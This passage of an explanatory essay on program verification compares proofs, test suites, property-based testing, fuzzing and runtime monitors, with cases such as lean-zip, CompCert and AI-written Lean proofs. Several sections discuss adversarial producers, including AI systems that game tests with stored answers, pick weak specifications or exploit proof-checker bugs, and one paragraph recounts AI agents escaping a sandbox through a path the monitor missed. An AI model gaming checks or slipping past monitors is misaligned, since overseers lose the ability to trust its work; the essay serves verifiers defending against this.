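# Tests, property checks and runtime monitors as partial evidence that a program is correct

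## What proofs, tests and monitors each promise

Program verification means finding out whether a program does what it is supposed to do. This requires a *specification*, a statement of what the program must do. The *producer* supplies the program, and the *verifier* decides whether to accept it. The producer can be a colleague, a contractor, a volunteer project or an AI system that writes code. The verifier can be a person or an automated check that decides which changes enter a larger system.

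A verifier working only from the program text could easily spend more effort establishing that a program is correct than the producer spent writing it, so verifiers ask for evidence. Evidence delivered with a program is called a *certificate* if checking it takes less effort than establishing correctness unaided. The clearest example comes from formal methods, the mathematical study of program correctness. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes tools that take a system, a model of its environment and a required property, then report whether the system has that property in the modelled environment, sometimes with a proof when it does.

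Few programs come with such a proof. Hoare (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, found that proof played only a small direct role in large-scale programming. Thirty years later, Livshits (2026), in *The Specification Spectrum*, still puts most projects verified in Lean, a leading proof language, at tens of thousands of lines. A verifier usually gets a partial certificate instead: a list of passed tests, the log of a long automatic search for crashes, or an assurance that a monitor will watch the program in service.

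### A function that sorts a list

Sorting is a small task, and people still get its specification wrong. Let *f* be a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a list. The textbook chapter Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort* defines *f* as a correct sorting algorithm when two things hold for every list *x*:

- *f*(*x*) is in order: no element exceeds the one after it. (Empty lists and one-element lists count as in order.)
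- *f*(*x*) is a rearrangement of *x*: the same numbers, each appearing as often as before.

Without the rearrangement requirement, a function that always returns the empty list would count as a correct sort, as LiteratePrograms' *Insertion sort (ACL2)* points out. The requirement is easy to omit. Livshits illustrates random testing with a sort test that only compares each element of the output with its neighbour, and the empty-list function passes that test on every input. Two simpler tests in the same essay would catch the error, including one that checks that sorting [1, 3, 2] gives [1, 2, 3].

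### False passes and false alarms

A *false pass* is a program that passes the check but violates the specification. A *false alarm* is a program that the check rejects even though it meets the specification. A check is *sound* if it never gives a false pass and *complete* if it never gives a false alarm. Neither property alone makes a check useful, since a check that rejects every program is sound and one that accepts every program is complete.

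Testing also needs a *test oracle*, which decides whether an observed output is right. The term goes back to a 1978 paper by William Howden. For the sort, the oracle could be a stored answer, a property such as "the output is in order", a second sorting program, or a check that detects only crashes. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, measures oracles against a "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if every output it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts all right outputs.

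A perfect oracle correctly judges a single observed run, whereas the soundness of a check concerns the whole program. A perfect oracle for sorting is easy to write, because it only has to check that neighbouring numbers are in order and that each number appears as often in the output as in the input. But a test suite that uses this oracle will still pass a program that fails only on lists the suite doesn't include.

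Tests tend to miss real faults, while proof tools tend to raise false alarms. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* works through a function that returns the element just before *x* in a list. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, found a real fault: when *x* comes first, the function tries to read an element before the start of the list. After the repair, Dafny warned that the list might be empty. That was impossible at that point in the program, but the prover needed a hint to prove it. A test suite would not have raised that false alarm, but it would have missed the real fault unless its author thought to test a list with *x* first. Tests can also raise false alarms if their stored answers are wrong.

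### What a pass covers

A proof can show that a sorting program works on every list without running it on any. *Insertion sort* builds its output by taking the elements one at a time and inserting each into a list that is already in order. Suppose someone proves that inserting a number into an ordered list leaves it ordered. The empty list is ordered, so the result is ordered after any number of insertions. A similar argument shows that the result is a rearrangement of the input. Whoever writes the program can also build the proof into it. Frade, in *Verified Insertion Sort in Rocq*, sets students the exercise of writing a sort whose result comes with a certificate that it is ordered and a permutation of the input. Rocq, like Lean, is a system in which a machine checks each step of the proof.

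A test suite checks a program only on the inputs it includes. The *Software Foundations* chapter supplements its general theorem with one test, which checks that the function sorts the first eleven digits of pi. Passing this test shows that the function sorts that particular list correctly.

Property-based testing replaces hand-written inputs with a *generator*, code that produces random inputs, and replaces stored answers with a *property*, a statement that should hold for every valid input. The two parts of the sorting specification would serve as properties. A pass shows only that the properties held for the lists the generator produced.

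*Fuzzing* also runs the program on a very large number of automatically generated inputs, while checking for crashes or other detectable faults. Fuzzing that detects only crashes would never expose a sort function that returns its input unchanged. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) points out that fuzzing gives guarantees only about the kinds of fault the detector can recognise, and that proof is similarly limited because it shows correctness only relative to the specification.

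A *runtime monitor* is a component that watches a running program and reports or blocks violations of a stated rule. A monitor wrapped around the sort could check that each result is in order and is a rearrangement of the input, and withhold any list that fails. A caller would then never receive a wrong list through that wrapper, but might receive no list when it needed one. The wrapper also has to be the only way out, because a monitor blocks only what passes through it, as Kang and Kim (2026) stress in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*. Their example is the July 2026 breach, in which AI agents under test at OpenAI left an isolated environment through its package registry, a path the monitor did not cover.

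| Evidence | What a pass covers | What the verifier must trust | What is given up | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full proof | Every input | The specification, and the *trusted computing base*: proof checker, compiler, runtime, hardware | Completeness: some correct programs never get a proof | Highest by far to produce; much less to check |
| Test suite | The listed inputs | The expected answers and the code that runs the tests | Soundness on every unlisted input | Someone writes each case; running them is cheap |
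| Property-based test | The sampled inputs, for the stated properties | The properties and the generator | Soundness outside the sample, and for anything the properties omit | One generator and a few properties, then machine time |
| Fuzzing | The sampled inputs, for detectable faults | The fault detector | Soundness outside the sample, and for wrong answers that trigger no alarm | Mostly machine time |
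| Runtime monitor | The run it watches | The monitor, and that every relevant action passes through it | Knowledge before deployment; protection from faults outside the rule | Some slowdown on every run, for as long as the program is in use |

The cost column is approximate, and rigorous testing is also expensive. Hoare mentions reports from space software that comprehensive testing raised costs four times as much as less rigorous testing did.

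Other papers rank these methods on a scale. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes five levels that increase in both cost and rigour, from simulation, which gives "statistical coverage", through runtime monitoring to theorem proving. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) uses levels 0 to 10, with ad-hoc testing at level 1, a sound upper bound on the probability of failure at level 9, and a proof short enough for a human to read and check at level 10.

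Ranking evidence from weaker to stronger is useful for comparing a proof with a test suite, because both are produced before anyone relies on the program. The ranking fits monitors poorly, because a monitor checks later runs than a test does, and a verifier who must accept or reject the program today cannot inspect verdicts on runs that have not happened yet.

### Why testing refutes but does not establish

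"*f* sorts every list correctly" is a universal claim. One list that comes out wrong refutes it, and anyone can confirm the refutation by running *f* on that list again, but no single run can confirm the claim. Logicians call a claim that some case passes a finite check $\Sigma_1$ and a claim that every case passes $\Pi_1$, the notation used in Kang and Kim's title. One example is enough to prove the $\Sigma_1$ claim that a program has a fault, but a finite list of good results can prove the $\Pi_1$ claim that it has no fault only if the list is known to cover every case.

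The best-known statement of the point is in Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), which says that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". Dijkstra gave this as the corollary of an argument about a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers, though people usually quote the line alone. The circuit accepted 2⁵⁴ pairs of numbers, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. In a companion essay, *On the reliability of programs*, he assumed 2¹⁴ multiplications a second and got 30,000 years. The multiplier would perform a negligible fraction of the possible multiplications in its working life, but it had to be able to get all of them right because nobody could know in advance which ones would be needed.

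Modern hardware can test Dijkstra's multiplier exhaustively. At a billion multiplications a second, the 2⁵⁴ cases take about 208 days on one machine, or about five hours on a thousand. If every case passed, the test would establish the multiplier's correctness as firmly as a proof.

Doubling the word length to 64 bits makes exhaustive testing infeasible again, and no foreseeable hardware would change that. A sort that only receives lists of two 64-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ × 2⁶⁴ = 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that tried a billion a second would need roughly 10²² years. A billion such machines working in parallel would need about 10¹³ years, which is nearly 800 times the age of the universe. Even a test suite of a billion pairs would cover only about three inputs in every 10³⁰. A general sort has even more possible inputs, because it takes lists of any length.

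Dijkstra limited his remark to testers who treat the mechanism as a black box. A verifier who reads the code can do better. If the two-number sort is a single line that returns the pair unchanged when the first number is no larger than the second, and swapped otherwise, then every input falls into one of two classes. The program treats all members of a class alike, so two tests are enough, whereas exhaustive testing would require an infeasible 2¹²⁸. The newsletter essay lists this use of equivalence classes among the exceptions to Dijkstra's rule. But the two tests are enough only because of the argument that the classes are uniform, which is a small proof. A program with an extra line that mishandled one untested pair would pass the same two tests.

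That extra line also explains why engineers cannot test programs as they test bridges. Böhme recounts Rushby's 1992 comparison, in which a physical structure behaves continuously, so engineers can test a few critical points and predict the rest. Software is discontinuous, so good behaviour on one input gives little reason to expect it on the next. Böhme thinks this is too pessimistic, because some statistical methods don't require continuity and can bound what a failure-free run leaves undiscovered.

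### Three producers

Dijkstra was right about the logic, but most of the software that people came to depend on had been tested rather than proved correct. Hoare examined this puzzle in 1996. Two decades earlier, it had seemed reasonable to predict that unreliable components would severely limit the size of programs. By 1996, telephone exchanges were running on tens of millions of lines of code. An analysis by Mackenzie had reliably attributed several thousand deaths to dependence on computers, but only ten or so of these were due to software errors.

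Hoare's explanation came from factory quality control, where a test of a product is really a test of the methods that produced it. He later wrote in *Retrospective* (Hoare, 2009) that tests "test the programmer, not the program". If a program passes severe tests at the first attempt, and those tests were designed before the code existed, a systematic defect in the producer's methods becomes hard to believe. The same methods produced the program's behaviour on untested inputs, so passing the tests is also some evidence about that behaviour.

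If that is right, a verifier has to ask what kind of programmer wrote the program. A careful producer works from the specification and tries to break the program before handing it over. A careless producer also means to meet the specification, but checks little and fixes only the faults that the verifier's tests reveal. An adversarial producer optimises for passing the check rather than meeting the specification, whether by intent or through training. An AI system whose training rewarded passed tests can fit this description without malice, and so can a programmer with a deadline. Hoare saw the danger that programmers under time pressure would adapt a program to its tests, and advised designing far more tests than anyone could run and choosing among them at random at the last minute.

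Suppose a careless producer, a careful one and an adversarial one each submit a sorting program that passes the same fifty tests. The pass is evidence of correctness to the extent that a faulty program from that producer would probably have failed. A careless producer's faults tend to affect many inputs. A fault that spoils one list in ten survives fifty randomly chosen lists with probability 0.9⁵⁰, about half a percent, so a first-time pass removes a good deal of doubt (and much less if the producer has already patched failures on those same lists). A careful producer has probably removed such faults already. A fault that spoils one list in ten thousand survives fifty tests 99.5% of the time, so the pass adds little to our confidence, which rests mainly on how the producer works. An adversarial producer who has seen the fifty lists can store their answers and return the empty list for everything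 else. That program is as certain to pass as a correct one, so the pass is no evidence of correctness.

The same difference limits Böhme's reply to Rushby. Böhme grants that it is trivial to write a program with a branch that random inputs almost never reach, but answers that typical programs are not like that. This is a fair answer for careful and careless producers, but an adversarial producer has good reason to supply such a program. Trust in a machine-checked proof depends much less on who sent it. Kang and Kim observe that the checker decides each candidate proof by the same finite computation, however the proof was produced, so a verifier with the right specification and a sound checker can accept a proof from a producer they do not trust.

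## Asking for a full proof, and what it still leaves to trust

A verifier who asks for a full proof must first decide what it should establish. A statement about a function usually has a *precondition*, which describes the inputs the function must handle, and a *postcondition*, which describes what must then be true of the result. The sort has no precondition, because it must handle every list, so both parts of its specification belong to the postcondition. A function that returns the smallest element of a list needs a precondition, because an empty list has no smallest element.

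In Lean or Rocq (until recently called Coq), a finished proof is a piece of data, the *proof object*. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) describes how Rocq represents and checks proofs. Each theorem corresponds to a type, much as "integer" is a type in an ordinary programming language, and a proof of the theorem is an expression of that type. A small program, the *kernel*, checks that the expression has the type. The expression may take months to find or come from a lucky guess by an AI model, but the kernel examines only the finished object. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020), a survey of verified software, uses the term "de Bruijn criterion" for the requirement that a system produce proof objects that a small kernel can check.

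ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a decompressor written in Lean that at one point reads a block of bytes and takes the first one, which would be a fault if the block were empty. The author attached a two-step proof that it never is. A block of this kind always has a declared length of one, and the reading function always returns exactly the declared number of bytes. Lean checks the proof during compilation, so the program doesn't need to check for an empty block at run time.

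### Proof-carrying code

George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) applied the idea to programs from strangers. Suppose an operating system lets its users install small filters that pick out the network packets they want. A filter runs fastest inside the system itself, but there a faulty or malicious one could overwrite the system's memory. Necula's scheme works as follows:

1. The verifier publishes a safety policy, which states what a filter may assume when it starts and which memory it may read and write.
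2. The producer sends the filter's machine code together with a proof that the code obeys the policy.
3. The verifier runs a simple program over the code it has received. This program computes a logical formula, the *verification condition*, whose truth guarantees that the code obeys the policy.
4. A small checker tests whether the proof that came with the code proves that formula.

If the proof passes, the verifier can run the filter at full speed, without monitoring its memory accesses.

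The verifier derives the formula from the code it is about to run, so a proof about another program, or of an easier theorem, fails at step 4. If somebody alters the code on the way, the formula usually changes and the old proof is no longer valid, but if it still proves the new formula, the altered code is safe too.

The proof guarantees only that the program follows the policy. For example, a filter that discards every packet touches no forbidden memory, so it can carry a valid proof.

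### What the lean-zip theorem covers

A recent case shows how much can lie outside a theorem. zlib is a C library for compressing data, and countless systems include it. de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, reports an experiment by Kim Morrison, a colleague at the organisation that develops Lean. Claude, a general-purpose AI model made by Anthropic, rewrote zlib in Lean with minimal human guidance, got the new version through the library's existing test suite, and then proved theorems about it. AI Engineer (2026) puts the effort at about a week and the result at 32,000 lines of proof. The main theorem about this program, lean-zip, amounts to this:

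> For every sequence of bytes *d* shorter than 2³⁰ bytes, and every compression level *k*, decompress(compress(*d*, *k*)) = *d*.

The precondition limits the theorem to data under one gibibyte. de Moura calls the limit an artefact of the proof, because the AI gave its functions a budget of steps and chose a bound on the data that was sufficient to complete the argument. The limit was gone by June. In the version that Lean (2026) presents, the caller names a maximum output size, and the theorem covers all data up to that size. But the slides of de Moura's March talk, *Lean* (2026), had already claimed a proof "For every possible input". The difference is harmless to someone compressing web pages, but the theorem would not have covered five-gigabyte backups, and a user would have learned this only from the formal statement.

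The postcondition leaves out more than the precondition does. If compress and decompress both returned their input unchanged, they would satisfy the round-trip theorem without compressing anything. A pair that used a format no other software could read would satisfy it too. De Moura reports round-trip proofs for two related formats, raw DEFLATE and gzip, but a pair that does nothing would also satisfy those theorems. He cites the test suite as evidence that lean-zip behaves like zlib.

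Other theorems could close this gap. According to kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the lean-zip proofs also cover Huffman coding and the CRC32 checksum, which are components of these formats. Neither account quotes a theorem that compares the whole decompressor with a separate formal statement of DEFLATE, and a verifier who needs files that other programs can read should look for one before relying on the proof. Such a theorem is feasible, since Senjak (2018) formalised the DEFLATE standard in Coq and proved that a compression algorithm is inverse to the decompression algorithm. Even then, checking that the formalisation matches the standard relies on testing, because the standard is written in English and no proof can show that a formal text means the same as an English one. Senjak describes the formalisation as "well-tested".

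### What fuzzing found in lean-zip

The round-trip theorem also leaves open what the decompressor does with data that its own compressor never produced, such as a corrupted or malicious file. The kirancodes.me post describes an experiment in April 2026 in which a Claude agent fuzzed lean-zip. The theorems and documentation were deleted first, so that the agent would not give up on learning that the code was verified. Sixteen fuzzers then ran for about 19 hours against the compressor, the decompressors and the code that unpacks archives, with tools that detect memory errors such as reading beyond the end of an array. In 105,823,818 executions, they found no memory faults in the verified Lean code, but they found two bugs outside it.

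One bug was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that provides basic services such as memory to every Lean program. To create an array of *n* bytes, the runtime requests 24 + *n* bytes, storing the sum as a 64-bit number. If *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes but reads up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes of data into that space, overwriting the memory beyond it. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this by declaring an enormous compressed size. The overflow affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

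The other bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files. The parser requested as much memory as the header declared, without checking that figure against the file's actual size. A tiny file whose header declared several exabytes therefore crashed the program, which gives an attacker an easy way to deny service. The ordinary unzip program makes this check and does not crash. Nobody had proved anything about the parser. kirancodes.me nevertheless introduces the code under test as "purely the verified code", parser included, and corrects this only when explaining the bug. If someone who had just examined the project closely could misstate which code was verified, a verifier with only a summary could easily do the same.

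kirancodes.me calls the absence of memory faults the remarkable result, and credits verification. The credit probably belongs more to the Lean language than to the round-trip theorem. A fuzzer that attacks a decompressor feeds it mostly malformed data, about which the theorem is silent. Lean normally demands either a proof or a runtime check for each array access, in every program, whether or not anyone proves a theorem about it. The agent itself, which did not know of the proofs, attributed the result to Lean's type system. The experiment is therefore good evidence that lean-zip is memory-safe. It is weak evidence about whether lean-zip decompresses other programs' files correctly, because wrong output need not cause a crash or a memory error.

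### Trusting the compiler and the checker

An older study found the same pattern in CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof. A compiler translates source code into machine code. In 2011 researchers tested CompCert and its competitors with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. As Ringer and colleagues recount, Csmith exposed 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two dominant open-source compilers, and none in the verified parts of CompCert. The bugs it found in CompCert were in the front end, which was unverified at the time. CompCert's developers have since verified front-end passes too.

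CompCert's theorem also has conditions. As Monniaux and Boulmé state it, the machine code behaves as the source program does if the compiler succeeds and the source program never does anything that the C language leaves undefined. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a C program that reads past the end of an array. Despite the proof, some versions of CompCert could produce wrong code without warning. The theorem is about mathematical models of C and the processor, and the proof doesn't detect mistakes in either model.

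CompCert's trusted computing base also includes the software that turns the proved text into a running program. Rocq translates CompCert into another language, OCaml, and the result is then linked with handwritten OCaml code. Monniaux and Boulmé give a small example of how this can go wrong. They declare in Rocq that an outside function returns a number of at least 3, then link the declaration to a function that returns 0. Rocq accepts a proof that a certain test is always true, but the compiled program prints false. They found no declarations of this kind in CompCert itself.

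The kernel can also have bugs. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an estimate of one critical bug a year in Coq. One of these bugs made it possible to prove "false", from which every other statement follows, by using a data type with more than 255 alternatives. They consider it highly unlikely that anyone would exploit such a bug by accident, and they assume that CompCert's designers would not do so on purpose. This assumption is reasonable for CompCert, but a verifier cannot make it about an adversarial producer. Training that rewards an AI system for every proof the checker accepts also rewards it for exploiting the checker's bugs.

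Some precautions take little effort. Several teams have written independent kernels for Lean, in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and de Moura points out that if two of them disagree, that exposes a bug that neither would reveal alone. The verifier should also list the *axioms*, statements that a proof assumes without proving them, and search for Lean's keyword "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof. Rocq has settings that switch off parts of the kernel's checking, and its separate checker can report whether a project used them.

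### When the specification is wrong

None of these precautions helps if the theorem is the wrong one. In *Verifying Verified Code*, Priya, Zhou and colleagues (2021) looked for such errors in a C library from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that came with 169 "unit proofs". Like a test, a unit proof calls one function and asserts what should be true afterwards. But it leaves the inputs open, and a tool called a *bounded model checker* searches for any input, up to a fixed size, that breaks an assertion. They moved all 169 to a second tool with somewhat different assumptions and investigated the failures. In the appendix they describe seven bugs, several of them at least two years old. Six were in the specifications and one was in the library's own code, although in the introduction they report no new bugs there.

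One unit proof was supposed to show that a multiplication function detects *overflow*, a result too large for the computer to store, but its author had written the condition for overflow in addition. The proof passed because, to save time, it checked only 0 and the largest 64-bit number as the first factor, and the wrong condition happened to hold for both. AWS then corrected the assertion, but for this tool the library replaced its multiplication function with the tool's own overflow check, so the repaired proof compared the tool with itself and examined none of the library's code. Another unit proof placed its assertion in a branch that could run only if a number was both below one limit and above a higher one, so no execution could reach the assertion and violate it. Priya and colleagues caught this with *vacuity detection*, which reports assertions that no execution can reach.

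An audit of AI-written proofs found faulty specifications on a much larger scale. CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 small programming problems in Lean. For each problem, an AI system writes a formal specification from an English description and proves it equivalent to a human-written reference specification. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three AI systems on all 161 problems and judged 80 of the reference specifications to be arguably wrong. The CLEVER team reviewed these findings and accepted all of them.

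Of the 80 errors, 48 were mistakes in expressing an idea in Lean. The most common was writing "and" instead of "if ... then". For example, a specification of sorting might require that the list is non-empty *and* its smallest element comes first, when it should require that *if* the list is non-empty, *then* its smallest element comes first. No function can satisfy the wrong version, because it is always false for the empty list. Other errors made a specification so weak that incorrect programs could satisfy it.

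| Problems for which the system proved its program correct | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the reference specification (of 161) | 104 | 105 | 77 |
| ... where the reference was sound (of 78) | 70 | 72 | 53 |
| ... where the reference was flawed | 34 | 33 | 24 |
| Against the system's own specification (of 161) | 154 | 155 | 140 |
| ... and proved that specification equivalent to the reference | 60 | 57 | 38 |

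On problems with a sound reference specification, the two stronger systems proved about nine in ten programs correct. But nearly a third of each system's proofs against the reference specifications showed that a program met a flawed specification. Lean correctly accepted all of these proofs, because each one proved the theorem as stated.

The systems did best when they wrote their own specifications. Between them they produced a proved program for 158 of the 161 problems. That figure alone shows little, because whoever writes the specification can choose one that the program satisfies. Anyone could fully prove a sort function that always returns the empty list if the specification required only ordered output. Sosso and colleagues found no such trickery, and most of the specifications seem to have been reasonable. Of the 157 feasible problems, Claude proved a program against a defensible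 specification of its own for 151. But AI systems judged which specifications were defensible, and the researchers inspected those judgements for Claude. Claude had a machine-checked link to the reference for only 60 problems.

Even a proof that two specifications are equivalent can be vacuous. In CLEVER, equivalence means that a function meets one specification on all inputs if and only if it meets the other on all inputs. This is trivially true if no function can meet either specification, and Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. Sosso and colleagues suggest asking for an example program that provably meets each specification, which would rule these cases out.

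de Moura writes that "A proof cannot be gamed." This holds for a theorem that the verifier has chosen, or has at least read and understood, as in Necula's scheme, where the verifier publishes the policy. When the producer supplies both the theorem and the proof, the verifier still has to judge whether the theorem is the right one. de Moura would probably not object, since he expects specification to become the core discipline of engineering.

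### What a proof costs, and when it is within reach

Before AI systems could write proofs, full verification was practical only for exceptional software. The first correctness proofs for seL4, an operating-system kernel, took around 20 person-years, according to Ringer and colleagues. ImperialViolet, citing the project's retrospective, reports that the team spent about ten times as long on proving as on design and implementation, and wrote more than 20 lines of proof for each line of C. In CompCert, specifications and proofs made up 87% of the original 35,000 lines. Verifying AWS's authorisation engine took experts four person-years, according to *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026). The AWS unit proofs, which guarantee less, take less work. *AutoSOUP* (Amusuo, Le Lievre and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of 1,500 lines of code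 per person-month, at which a library of 20,000 lines would take one person over a year.

AI has sharply reduced the work a proof takes in some cases. The ImperialViolet author wanted to prove four properties of the decoding table in the Lean decompressor, including that every entry leads to a valid next entry. Several AI models could each do it unaided in about 20 minutes, for a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription, though they had to rewrite some of the program to make it easier to reason about. In a larger project, Ilya Sergey formalised and verified the part of Move, a programming language for blockchains, that checks references to data. With Claude's help, he produced 39,000 lines of Lean in 27 working days. De Moura gives an estimate of five to six months for the same work without AI. These comparisons are rough, since nobody did the same proof both ways, but even if the 20-minute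 figure were too low by a factor of ten, that proof would have taken less than four hours.

Results for existing C code are less encouraging. Fan and colleagues asked AI models to write the specifications and hints that VeriFast, a verifier for programs that manipulate memory directly, needs to complete a proof. Only 31.4% of the attempts on 303 functions passed. In a sample of the failures, 94% of the errors came from poor knowledge of this kind of tool rather than faulty logic, so models newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, the study's best performer, may well do better. Amusuo and colleagues automated the writing of unit proofs for embedded operating systems and completed verification for 93% of their targets, but exposed only 66.7% of the vulnerabilities in their evaluation. A unit proof depends on assumptions about the surrounding code, and one wrong assumption can hide a fault. In their example,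 a function can return 10, but the proof assumes it returns less than 10, which hides a write past the end of an array.

A full proof is a realistic demand for a fairly small program with clear inputs and outputs, written in a language designed for proof, if a precise specification exists independently of the producer. De Moura acknowledges that zlib was a favourable case because it has a clean written standard and a simpler task than a database or a distributed system. Where no standard exists, he suggests using a slow, obviously correct program as the specification and proving the fast program equivalent to it. The verifier may also have to accept a slower program, as with the ImperialViolet decompressor, which runs ten times slower than the standard one. Its author doesn't know whether AI models can keep up with the proofs that larger systems would need.

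Much everyday software lacks a specification precise enough to prove anything against. The verifier has only a description in ordinary language and some examples of what the program should do.

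## Writing a test suite and finding independent expected answers

A verifier can turn examples like these into a test suite. Each test gives the program an input and compares the result with an expected answer. A small suite for the sorting function might look like this:

| Input | Expected answer | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| [] | [] | Empty list |
| [7] | [7] | One element |
| [3, 1, 2] | [1, 2, 3] | Ordinary unsorted list |
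| [2, 2, 1] | [1, 2, 2] | Repeated number |
| [5, −4, 0] | [−4, 0, 5] | Negative number |

If *f* passes, the verifier knows that it sorted these five lists correctly but can't conclude that it sorts any other list correctly. An adversarial producer can pass any finite suite with a lookup table that stores the expected answers and returns the empty list for every other input. Adding tests only makes the table longer, and infinitely many lists remain untested.

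A passing test rules out some programs. An article in *Communications of the ACM* gives the example of an unknown function whose value at 6 is 34. The function cannot be squaring, which would give 36, but it could be 5*x* + 4, 6*x* − 2 or any of infinitely many others.

### Classes of inputs

People generalise from examples because they expect a program to treat similar inputs alike. A tester divides the possible inputs into classes and tries one or two from each, as the third column of the table suggests. Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, calls this assumption a "uniformity hypothesis" and traces it to Weyuker and Ostrand. Write OK(*d*) for "the program gives the right answer on input *d*". For a class $D_i$, the hypothesis is

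$$\exists d \in D_i\ \mathrm{OK}(d) \;\Rightarrow\; \forall d \in D_i\ \mathrm{OK}(d)$$

The assumption is that if the program handles one member of the class correctly, it handles them all correctly. The lookup table was designed to break this assumption, since it gets [3, 1, 2] right and [3, 2, 1] wrong.

A program written in good faith can break it too. Many library sorts use insertion sort on short lists and switch to a faster method on long ones. The five lists above are all short, so they would never trigger the faster method, and a fault in it would go unnoticed. The specification doesn't mention the switch, so a tester who hasn't read the code has no reason to treat long lists as a separate class. But if the programmer forgot about repeated numbers, a tester who reads only the code will find no reminder of them there. It is therefore worth drawing classes from both the specification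 and the code.

*A Theory of Test Selection from Formal Specifications* (Bernot, 1992) describes such hypotheses as the gap between passing the tests and being correct. The stronger the hypothesis, the fewer tests the suite needs. Five lists are enough if the tester assumes that length never matters, but a more cautious tester would include lists of many lengths.

### When passing tests would prove correctness

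Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, worked out what would have to be true for a passed suite to prove that a program has no faults. Their conditions apply to the *criterion* by which a tester selects a suite, such as "one list of every length from 0 to 20". Many different suites satisfy that criterion. Bougé's account gives the conditions formally, and in words they are:

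- A criterion is *reliable* for a program if all suites that satisfy it give the same verdict. The program passes all of them or fails all of them.
- A criterion is *valid* for a program if, whenever the program gets some input wrong, at least one suite that satisfies the criterion fails.

Suppose a criterion is both valid and reliable, and the program passes one suite that satisfies it. If the program had a fault, then by validity it would fail some other suite that satisfies the criterion. By reliability it would also fail the first suite. But it passed that suite, so it has no fault.

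For example, a faulty sort function might return its input unchanged. The criterion "any three lists that are already in order" is reliable for this program because every suite that meets it passes, but it is not valid because none of those suites exposes the fault. The criterion "any three lists" is valid because some suites that meet it expose the fault, but it is not reliable because a suite of three ordered lists would still pass. Testing every possible input is both reliable and valid, but it would never finish when the lists can have any length.

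It is hard to show that a practical criterion meets both conditions. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a 1997 survey by Zhu, Hall and May, cites a 1976 result by Howden that no computable criterion meets both. It also cites Weyuker and Ostrand's observation that, for any given program, every criterion is either reliable or valid. If a criterion is not valid, the program has a fault but passes every suite that satisfies the criterion, so all those suites give the same result and the criterion is reliable.

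For a correct program, every criterion is both reliable and valid, even "test the empty list and stop". Whether a weak criterion is reliable and valid therefore depends on whether the program is correct, which is what the verifier is trying to find out. The criterion also has to be reassessed after every repair to the program. Goodenough and Gerhart acknowledged that their theorem is useful in practice only if someone can show that a test is reliable. Bougé concludes that testing of this kind is a special case of proof, in which someone first proves that the criterion is good enough and a machine then runs the tests, as with the one-line sort of two numbers.

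### Expected answers that move with the fault

Expected answers for a sort are very easy to produce. For a tax calculation or a flight simulator, someone has to find out what the right answer is, and this difficulty is called the *oracle problem*. Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, observe that oracles in practice are rarely sound, for example because they check only some of the program's outputs. A test of a bank transfer that checks only the receiving account would pass a program that credits that account without debiting the sender's.

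The easiest way to get an expected answer is to run the program and record what it returns. *PROGRESS* (Mo, Ulfat and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger with a program that reads messages but swaps two characters, so that "abc" comes out as "acb". An automatic test generator runs the program and records "acb" as the expected answer. The test then passes while the fault remains and fails if anybody fixes it.

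Mo and colleagues planted 562 faults in methods from 25 Java systems, one at a time. They then ran EvoSuite, which searches for inputs that exercise as much of the code as possible and adds checks based on the results it observes. Its tests caught none of the faults. This was certain in advance because EvoSuite derived its checks from the faulty versions, so the result illustrates the problem but does not measure how common it is. Recorded answers are still useful for detecting when a later version behaves differently, provided the recorded version was right.

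For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model, read the documentation and code and wrote properties describing what each method was meant to do. Those properties caught 328 of the 562 faults (58%). They did well when a method returned plainly wrong values but caught only 16 of 80 boundary faults, such as ">" in place of "≥". Mo and colleagues had first discarded 64 of the 880 properties because these failed on the original program, before any fault was planted. A verifier who has only one version of the program cannot filter properties this way and would have to investigate each of those failures as a possible fault.

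### A test that calls the program it is testing

A test can take its expected answer from the program it is checking in ways that are much harder to see than pasting in unchecked output. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) reports this mistake in the tests of SECTOR, an air traffic control simulator. Aircraft that have to wait fly round a racetrack-shaped holding pattern, whose width should be twice the aircraft's turning radius. One test checked that the width flown by the simulated aircraft was within 6% of the expected width. However, it computed the expected width using the simulator's own turning-radius function and the speed at which the simulated aircraft was actually flying.

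Suppose that a fault makes the aircraft fly at 200 knots when it should fly at 230. The turning radius here varies with the square of the speed, so the pattern shrinks to (200/230)² ≈ 0.76 of its proper width. This is far outside the 6% tolerance. But the expected width shrinks by the same factor, and the test passes. In general, if *m* is the measured width and *e* the expected width, the test checks that *m*/*e* is between 0.94 and 1.06. A fault that multiplies both by *k* leaves the ratio unchanged:

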